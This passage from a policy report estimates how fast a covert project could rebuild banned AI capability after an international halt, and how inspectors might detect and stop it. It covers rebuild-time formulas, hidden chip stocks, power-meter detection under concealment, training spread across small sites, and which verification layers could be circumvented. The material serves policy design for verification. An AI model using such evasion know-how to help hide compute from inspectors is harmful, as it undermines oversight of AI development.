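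The score measures how efficiently a researcher uses experimental computation, so one who matches the best expert's result with half as much scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

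On this measure, a good AI researcher is a direct substitute for chips. If the 2.3-fold advantage carried over to a covert project's work, AI researchers could run as many useful experiments on its 10,000 H100e as the best human experts could on 23,000. The advantage might not carry over completely. Each run had a budget of roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little more than the original Transformer experiments, so TasteVal doesn't test judgment about which ideas will work at a much larger scale. The recent acceleration is also uncertain, because when Jaffe and Sherburn compared the final quality of the results instead of the computation saved, they found no change in the trend, with scores doubling every 14.6 months.

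Models seem weaker at deciding what to work on. In August 2026, Anthropic published a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers' picks matched the benchmark's labels about 77 percent of the time and models' picks about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models got the broad directions right but did much worse on specific approaches. The test counts a good idea as a miss if nobody published it that year, so it may understate the models' ability.

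A project that is rebuilding something has less need to choose problems, because its problem is already fixed. An engineer trying to repeat a known training run mostly needs to find which settings work, which is much closer to what TasteVal measures. A project seeking superintelligence would have to choose its own research directions, so the weaker results are more relevant to it.

### How much AI already speeds up research

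Early in November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic based on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and the company has told investors that it may soon reach that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already reached it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

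Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, matching 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect that large by November below 4 percent. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028.

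Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives July or September. Extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, while employees' own reports of how much AI helps them give mid-2028. Adjusting the group's full model to fit METR's estimate gives February 2027. These methods rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from one company. The group also wrote that it had published quickly and might have made errors. There are some signs of a speedup at OpenAI too. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on the company's coding tool Codex merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

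Anthropic has far more chips than any plausible covert project, so the lack of a bottleneck there is weak evidence about what AI researchers could achieve on a small hidden cluster.

### Why AI researchers would still need chips

A covert project could replace many missing experts with a fairly small share of its chips. Suppose it has 10,000 H100e and a downloaded model with a trillion weights, which fits on sixteen H100s. A tenth of the chips could run about 60 copies. If each copy handled 30 tasks at once, the project would have nearly 2,000 AI workers, compared with the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. The project wouldn't have to recruit these workers or worry about them talking to journalists. It could get some of the same help from permitted models, but their owners might notice suspicious requests. A downloaded model avoids that risk because it runs entirely on the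 project's own machines.

The other 9,000 chips would be available for experiments. They could finish a trial of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so the team could test many ideas at that scale. A trial of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all of them for more than ten months. If a method showed its value only at that scale, 2,000 AI researchers would have to wait as long for the result as 20 people would. But the AI researchers could choose the trial more wisely, which might save the project several failed ones.

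Some researchers think AI could get around this limit by improving its own software so quickly that the number of chips would hardly matter. The usual model of such an explosion centers on a quantity r, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. More efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. With a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and gradually slows if r is less than 1.

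Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many are too low because they assume that k is 3, when it may be closer to 10. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which biases them upward. On balance, Ho expects chips to be a strong bottleneck and considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in one year once AI does all the research. With that gain, 10,000 hidden chips would do the work of a billion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the scale that training hardware can support, so even brilliant AI researchers would run out of improvements that their chips could use.

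In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell suggested that even with millions of AI researchers, progress might also depend on how well they could divide up the work and combine the results. This would hold back the largest developers most. A hidden project with 2,000 AI workers would have less to coordinate, so its disadvantage might be smaller than one would expect from counting chips.

### Why a late halt is easier to outrun

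Suppose governments plan to ban a fixed level of capability but wait a year. The delay would roughly double the hidden stock of chips and let methods improve for another year at the pace of an open race. With k = 3, the banned training run would need a third of the computation, and the larger stock would finish it in about a sixth of the time. With Ho's k of 10, it would take about a twentieth of the time.

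The delay would also leave better AI researchers publicly available. If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months in research skill, then after a halt in March 2027 anyone could still download a model about as good at choosing experiments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. If the halt came a year later and efficiency in using experimental computation doubled every three months, the downloadable model would be about 37 times as efficient as the best human experts. That estimate is probably too high, because some experiments are unavoidable even for a researcher who chooses them well. The trend in final results is slower and would bring a little less than a doubling in a year.

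An early halt would leave a covert project with weaker models, and it would have to use scarce chips to improve them before they could replace good human researchers. Until then, the project would need more people, which makes a leak more likely. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the difference between an early halt and a later one could become very large within a year. They think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

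## Rebuild times from the four starting points

Dividing the computation a training run needs by the computation a hidden stock of chips can do each year gives a first estimate of rebuild time. Better methods shorten that time, and most of the other work a project has to do lengthens it. The formula, worked times and ranges here are this report's own calculations from published figures and some guesses, not published forecasts. Some of the guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten.

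### The time for one training run

Let C be the FLOP that the run needs with the methods known when the halt begins, r the FLOP that the hidden chips deliver in a year, and k the factor by which better methods cut the requirement each year. A project can start training at once, or it can wait w years and then do a smaller run:

T = w + (C ÷ r) ÷ k^w

Waiting is worthwhile only if it saves more training time than it costs. If ln k × C ÷ r is greater than 1, the best choice of w gives

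T = (1 + ln(ln k × C ÷ r)) ÷ ln k

Otherwise the project should start at once, and T is C ÷ r. Epoch AI used a similar trade-off to estimate how long a training run can usefully last when methods, hardware and budgets keep improving.

One H100 running at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year. The right value of C is less certain. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts a 2026 run at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and tentatively identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5. A round 10²⁷ seems reasonable for a halt at the end of 2026.

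The likely size of the hidden stock depends on how hard someone tries to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that inspectors could find most sites down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody concealed them, but couldn't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A stock of 500,000, the top of Scher's range for missed chips, would be close to the 615,000 that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023.

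| Hidden H100e | k | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 (no progress) | 4.0 years | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 10,000 | 3 | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 100,000 | 1 to 3 | 5 months | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1 to 3 | 1 month | 2 months |

With 10,000 chips and a k of 3, the fastest way to complete the larger run is to wait two years, by which time it needs about a ninth of the computation, and then train for eleven months. Starting immediately would take almost eight years. With 100,000 chips, waiting saves no time at these rates. Better methods therefore help a small project far more than a large one.

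The earlier evidence on methods suggested a k between 1.5 and 3 under a halt that restricts research. In the debate over *AI 2040*, a member of the AI Futures Project imagined a tenfold or hundredfold improvement in ten years, which works out to a k of 1.3 to 1.6, near the low end of that range.

A project that had to find every method itself might do worse. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better methods come from growing investment in computing power, so in its model the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows only as fast as computing power allows. Because a hidden stock of computing power doesn't grow, the model, taken literally, implies that the project's own k would fall towards 1, though the project could still use whatever other people published.

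### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' research budgets with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final runs took 9.6 percent of the budget at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The companies therefore spent about four to ten times as much on research computing as on the final runs. Some of that paid for basic research and unreleased models, which a project with one fixed target could skip.

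Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can see what worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation, and according to Anthropic, it also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A model with a small final training run can still be expensive to develop. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI probably used more total computation to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

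The chips may also run at a lower share of their top speed than assumed in the formula. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining used only 15 to 35 percent of the chips' top speed, partly because the H800s in their calculation have slower memory and links than H100s. They assumed an even lower percentage for trial-and-error post-training, in which the model spends much of its time producing answers. At 20 percent of top speed, every run in the table would need twice as much chip time. Lower-precision arithmetic could recover some of that.

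Extra chips can't shorten work that has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho (2025) point out in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that developers do a series of trial runs before a large increase in scale, and suggest this may be one reason GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A project with 500,000 chips might therefore need many months to prepare for a two-month run.

It also needs somewhere to put the chips. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus data center in just over four months, while the industry would normally consider sixteen months very impressive for a similar project. Neither figure accounts for keeping a site secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It adds that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government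 might generate the power without using the public grid.

Recruiting staff, collecting data and repeating failed runs also add time, though a project can do some of this while it builds. A project that lasted eight years would also lose about half its chips at the higher failure rate estimated earlier.

However, a follower may need far less than 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index. A project with 10,000 chips could do a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in 17 days.

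This comparison exaggerates the saving. Epoch labels its Grok 4 figure speculative, and the comparison with GPT-5 suggests that Grok 4 used much more computation than it needed. Moonshot may also have distilled stronger models, and benchmark scores tend to overstate how far followers have caught up. Even so, a tenfold saving in computation over the largest run is quite plausible for general abilities, though less so for a dangerous skill that permitted models won't demonstrate.

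Open-weight models could save still more by letting a project skip pretraining. AI researchers would help too, mainly by choosing better experiments.

### Ranges for each starting point

The next table adds the largest factors omitted so far, for a target that took 10²⁷ FLOP. For (b) and (c), the short end of each range assumes k = 3 and a site ready in four months, and the long end assumes k = 1.5 and a site ready in sixteen months. Former insiders use one to three times the chip time of a clean final run, which allows for some trials, a failed attempt or slow hardware. Builders with only public knowledge use four to ten times as much, in line with the budgets of the three companies.

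| Starting point | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e | What takes the time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Surviving weights | Days to 3 months | Days to 3 months | Days to 3 months | Getting a few dozen chips running | High |
| (b) Former insiders | 3 to 8 years | 1 to 3 years | 5 to 19 months | The training run, or the site if chips are plentiful | Medium |
| (c) Public knowledge | 4 to 11 years | 2 to 5 years | 9 months to 2 years | Experiments | Low |
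| (d) Never built before | 8 years or more | 6 years or more | 4 years or more | Finding out what works | Very low |

The times for (a) hardly depend on the size of the stock, because running a model takes little hardware. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight model that Moonshot launched in July, would fill the memory of 35 H100s at one byte per weight. Six standard eight-chip servers would hold it with room for the model's working memory. Those 48 chips would cost about $1.5 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and they would use roughly as much electricity as fifty American homes.

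Companies keep the sizes of their closed models secret, but even a model ten times as large as Kimi K3 would need only about 500 chips to run. A group could quietly buy such a cluster and find an engineer to set it up within a few months. A group that already has the chips could be running the model within days.

How much work a group can get from the model depends on how many copies it can run. A hacking group might need only one copy, but a project that wanted AI to do its research would need many. With 10,000 chips, the project could run about 200 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, but it would have no chips left for experiments.

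At (b), the estimate depends mostly on C ÷ r, so it is better for large stocks than for small ones. If the insiders know a recipe that needs a tenth of the compute, a project with 10,000 chips would have the times in the 100,000 column. The same is true at (c). This could shorten the estimate for 10,000 chips and public knowledge from 4–11 years to 2–5 years, and it is the main reason for low confidence in that row. The shortest times for 500,000 chips are probably too short, because a team must learn from its first experiment before running its second, however many chips it has.

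A later halt helps someone trying to rebuild a fixed capability. But if each halt bans the best model that exists at the time, a later halt also means a larger model to rebuild. With C growing fivefold a year and the hidden stock about twofold, a one-year delay would make the newest model's run take two and a half times as long on the hidden chips. The forum post that supplied the estimate for Mythos 5 also contains a forecast of a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run by 2028. On 100,000 chips, that run alone would take three and a half years at a k of 3 and seven years at 1.5.

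Nobody knows C at (d), so any result from the formula rests on a guess. Berg and Ho estimated that if the United States pooled its chips in a national project, it could do a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. If superintelligence needed a run that large with today's methods, the wait and the run would take the times in the table at a k of 3, and about 18, 13 and 9 years for the three stocks at a k of 1.5. The true requirement could be much larger or much smaller, and a larger run with the wrong methods might never produce superintelligence.

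Rebuild times can also be estimated from how much research slows with fewer chips. In a newer calculation with the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in computing power makes progress about six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The rate of progress first falls tenfold, because a tenth of the computing power allows only a tenth as much new training. It then partly recovers as better methods make each later computing operation more useful.

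OpenAI, for example, was using 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about half of them for research, according to Epoch AI. Its total had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. Two more years of that growth would give it about 14 million for research by the end of 2027, 28 times as many as a hidden project with 500,000. If the same relationship holds over that larger difference, one year of OpenAI's research would take the hidden project about 13 years, with a range of 6 to 20. This estimate assumes that the project learns nothing from outsiders and that a full year of research remains. Three months of remaining work would take it about three years.

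### Where the "months" and "decade" views still disagree

The two headline estimates, months and more than a decade, are mostly for different tasks. Rebuilding takes months if the weights survive. It can also take months for former insiders with hundreds of thousands of chips, or for anyone whose target is only slightly better than a model they can download. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is for superintelligence, which nobody has built. A project with 500,000 chips could repeat a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two months and still need until 2044 to reach superintelligence.

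A government with a working AI industry of its own falls between these cases. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that keeps going after the leader halts. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount a of the gap through its own research, plus a fraction δ of whatever gap remains by learning from the leader. If the gap is G at the start, catching up takes

ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months

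The follower slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to learn from the leader. In the main example, Gan assumes that a country six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, borrowing the twelve-month figure from the AI Futures Project. Gan uses that figure to work out how much the follower must be learning from the leader. In the simple version of the model, this learning accounts for about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress.

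With the same numbers, a follower that could learn nothing from the leader would take about 29 months to catch up. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that could learn from the leader and had as much computing power would need only 4.4 months. None of these figures is a measurement, but they show how a rival "six months behind" could need anything from four months to more than two years to catch up.

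Once the starting point is fixed, there is much less disagreement about (a). Someone who expects a covert project to take more than a decade can still accept that stolen weights work as soon as the chips are running. The remaining disagreement is about security, specifically whether a copy of the weights would survive.

Estimates for (b) and (c) can still reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Someone who thinks Kimi K2.5 shows that followers need few resources will expect a small hidden stock to be enough to rebuild within a few years, while someone who thinks Moonshot depended on stronger models and a busy industry around it will expect much longer. A strict halt would remove both the stronger models and the industry, so the longer times seem more likely for builders without insiders, but not by enough to rely on.

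The deepest disagreement is about (d). If Byrnes is right, training a superintelligence might take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in under an hour and a half. The chip columns would then be almost irrelevant, and nearly all the rebuild time would go into finding the method. But Byrnes guesses that such AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, which overlaps with the AI Futures Project's dates. Both could expect a covert project that started in 2030 to finish around 2044, but they would disagree about whether taking away its chips had delayed it.

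The estimate of a decade is uncertain even among those who think chips matter most. *Additional research for Plan A* says that further work could significantly improve the team's modeling of covert projects. The first number to improve is probably k. In the illustration with a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, raising k from 1.5 to 3 cuts the time on 500,000 chips from nine years to four. With k at 1.5, the project would need six to seven times as many chips to finish in four years.

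## What the estimates demand of verification and enforcement

A long rebuild time helps only if someone finds the covert project and stops it before it finishes. Ten years is plenty if inspectors need two years to find the project, and too little if they need eleven. The condition a halt has to meet is

rebuild time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act

Suppose inspectors notice a suspicious site fourteen months after a project starts. They need four months to get inside, governments argue for six months about what the inspectors saw, and shutting the site down takes two more, so the project runs for 26 months. Former insiders with 100,000 H100e might need only one to three years to rebuild the banned capability, so the shutdown could easily come too late.

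Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors should be very likely to catch a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI can learn from arms control, that finding a forbidden training run gives no warning if someone has already copied the finished model.

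### A two-year project and a ten-year project

Let p be the chance that inspectors find a given project in any one year. If p stays the same from year to year, the chance that the project stays hidden for n years is

(1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance of detection | Two-year project stays hidden | Ten-year project stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |

Inspectors with a 20 percent chance of detecting a project in any given year would probably miss a two-year project and probably catch a ten-year one. The difference grows if governments need a year to confirm the finding, decide and act. Inspectors would then have to find the two-year project in its first year, and would fail 80 percent of the time. They would have nine years to find the ten-year project, and would fail 13 percent of the time.

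Nuclear-test monitoring offers a standard to aim for. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the organization that monitors the test ban tries to detect one-kiloton explosions at least 90 percent of the time. To detect covert AI projects as reliably and leave a year to respond, inspectors would need an annual detection probability (p) of 90 percent for a two-year project and 23 percent for a ten-year one.

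The formula overstates the chance of detection over many years because it assumes that each year's chance is independent of the others. A method that can't detect a certain kind of site in the first year probably won't detect it in the ninth. If three projects in ten are undetectable by every method in use, the chance of staying hidden never falls below 30 percent.

### How long past programs stayed hidden

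Governments have run large forbidden weapons programs for many years without anyone proving it.

| Program | Began | Exposed | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | 1989 | 16 | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, then inspections |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence agencies |

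The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon began greatly expanding the work it forbade, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in 1992.

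The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's main nuclear center about twice a year during the 1980s, but checked only the material Iraq had declared. When the American-led air war began in January 1991, its planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors with much wider powers later identified about twenty. In June 1991, they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Coalition aircraft had bombed the main enrichment plant without knowing what it was. The plant reportedly had a 150-megawatt electricity supply, enough for more than 100,000 H100 AI chips.

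In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. Iran had started its centrifuge work seventeen years earlier. American intelligence reportedly already knew of the site. Intelligence agencies watched Iran much more closely after the announcement, and American, British and French leaders revealed the underground plant at Fordow in September 2009, before it had enriched any uranium.

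Together these four efforts stayed hidden for 45 years, which is about one exposure every eleven years, or a p of about 9 percent. At that rate, a two-year project would have an 83 percent chance of staying hidden and a ten-year project 39 percent. The true historical rate could be lower, because the list leaves out programs that nobody exposed, such as South Africa's, which built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before the country's president disclosed them in 1993. On the other hand, foreign governments often suspected the four listed programs years before they could prove anything, and only Fordow faced the kind of scrutiny a strict AI halt would bring.

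Uranium enrichment requires mined ore, and enriched uranium sheds particles that inspectors can pick up on a cloth months later. An AI training run leaves no residue, and anyone can copy the finished model in minutes. But a large cluster uses a lot of electricity, gives off nearly all of it as heat, and needs chips that come from a handful of factories. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are large, fixed and unmistakable, and biological laboratories, where the same tank might hold beer, vaccine or a weapon. Where a site falls in that range depends on its size, from a few dozen chips, which is closer to the laboratory, to 100,000, which is closer to the silo.

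### Counting chips

Most proposals start with tracking chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, favors this over searching for secret data centers, because chips come through a narrow supply chain and many small sites may be able to train a model together. It proposes registers and factory checks like those in the draft treaty, along with cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are.

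*How to Catch a GPU* divides verification into three tasks: ensuring that declared chips aren't used to break the rules, ensuring that new chips aren't diverted, and finding undeclared chips. If inspectors reliably prevent diversion, they need to search for undeclared chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips can reach a hidden site. A covert project would then have only the chips it set aside beforehand.

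Finding those chips is the hardest of the three tasks. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that governments could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million untraced. It treats that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is twice the top of Scher's range for missed chips, but Scher was guessing how many a full inspection effort would miss, while Epoch had only public records.

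### Checking what declared data centers do

Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. One method is for the operator to log every job and for inspectors to rerun a random sample on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Any chip time they can't account for could be used to cheat. If they can account for 97 percent of chip time in a data center with 10,000 H100s, the rest is equivalent to 300 chips running full-time. Over a year, those could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Inspectors therefore have to account for nearly all chip time or use a second method.

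Power readings could help reveal secret training. Training draws electricity in a regular rhythm, while answering users' questions usually does not. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a facility-wide power meter could detect this rhythm when the operator was trying to hide it. With a day of readings, they detected 87 percent of training runs even against the strongest concealment they found.

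The meter's false-alarm rate was set at 0.1 percent. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. If each were tested once a day at that rate, inspectors would get a false alarm about every two days. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the meter, so false alarms could be more frequent.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describe six largely separate layers of verification:

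- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built. The three that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues think a determined government could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. They limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they don't cover a group running a stolen model on fifty chips.

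*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on what data centers compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It assumes deliberately difficult conditions, including rapid progress in methods and military secrets on the same machines. Other researchers are more hopeful about verification.

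| Measure | When it could be ready | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | Immediately, if governments allow access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews | Within a year | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Secure monitoring devices added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
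| Monitoring for Plan A's licensed data centers | One to two years | *Introducing Plan A* |
| Rules on data center computing in general | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

If a halt began in 2027, most of the technical tools for verifying it would be missing. As a crude substitute, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. This is technically simple, but businesses would lose the use of the chips, and governments would be under pressure to turn them back on before better tools were ready. Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial monitoring hardware for Plan A at under $10 billion and say monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

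### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites work well against large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that the machinery needed to cool billions of dollars of equipment is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a satellite-image classifier that, in its test, recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that company announcements did not always match the construction visible from above. Images show buildings, generators and cooling equipment, but not how many chips are inside or what they are doing.

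Electricity records could help detect smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty American homes use. Power companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers once stole electricity at about 4,000 sites, each drawing perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

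Parshall also worked out how many random inspections would catch a training run spread over many small sites. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP within two years would need about 131 clusters of sixteen chips, somewhere among roughly 235,000 American businesses large enough to house one. At 2,649 inspections a year, each business has a 2.25 percent chance of a visit in two years, so the chance that inspectors miss all 131 is

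(1 − 0.0225)^131 ≈ 5 percent

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need ten times as many sites, and 267 inspections a year would be enough. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only thirteen sites, so inspectors would have to carry out about 24,000 inspections a year. That is possible, since the American workplace safety agency carries out around 30,000 a year, but under less favorable assumptions the number needed rises to 40,000.

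Better methods would therefore make the inspectors' work much harder. If the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year, a run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of a halt takes 10²⁵ after two to six years, and inspectors need nine times as many visits. Parshall assumes every visit to a hidden cluster finds it and the authority can trust its own country's electricity data. Parshall's method suits a government looking for a private group, but foreign inspectors looking for a government's project would have to rely on data from the government they suspected.

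### Watching researchers and rewarding whistleblowers

People exposed the Soviet program when satellites had not, and every covert project needs people who could do the same. Suppose each member has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member reports it that year is then 86 percent for a project with 2,000 members and 18 percent for one with 200.

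The Soviet record suggests that 0.1 percent could be far too high for a police state. If the biological program employed 30,000 people on average, it accumulated almost half a million person-years of work before Pasechnik defected. At that rate, a project with 2,000 members would have a 0.4 percent chance of exposure each year. Many of the Soviet program's employees didn't know what the work was for, and most couldn't leave the country. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

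Governments can try to make whistleblowing more likely. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, legal protection, secure ways to report and regular in-person interviews, since a government might stop its employees from contacting anyone. They point to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Three people who reported misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer who exposed a secret AI project would probably also need to move to another country.

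Inspectors can also monitor the researchers, through the interviews and company auditors that Scher suggested. American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors. Such monitoring would seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, and it becomes less useful as AI takes over the work. If a project replaced 1,800 of its 2,000 researchers with copies of a model, only 200 researchers would be left who might talk.

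### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Once inspectors find a project, governments need a response that works within the time left. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as destroying AI infrastructure.

Sanctions can take years to impose. The exile group revealed the nuclear site at Natanz in August 2002, and the United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran more than four years later, in December 2006. Most estimates for a covert project with 500,000 H100e to rebuild an existing capability are under two years. Sanctions could still affect a project that needed a decade, and the threat of them might deter a government from starting one.

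Sabotage can be faster, but its effects may not last. The computer worm Stuxnet, which reporters have attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. A covert AI project couldn't easily replace lost chips under an effective halt, so damage to its hardware would probably delay it longer than Stuxnet delayed Iran.

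Military strikes have a mixed record of stopping nuclear programs. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraq then put far more people and money into secret enrichment. Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor in September 2007 seems to have ended that project. An attack on a data center could destroy years' worth of chips, but it would achieve little if someone had already copied the model's weights.

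Parshall uses a standard formula from the theory of arms inspection for when a government that weighs only costs and benefits would cheat:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating if the gain equals the penalty, but the chance must be 90 percent if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent control of world affairs might think the gain was hundreds of times larger than any sanction, in which case punishment alone wouldn't deter it. The formula also assumes that a cheat who is caught gains nothing, which is true only if somebody stops the project in time.

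### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can deter each other without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would make a bid for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if necessary, by attacking data centers.

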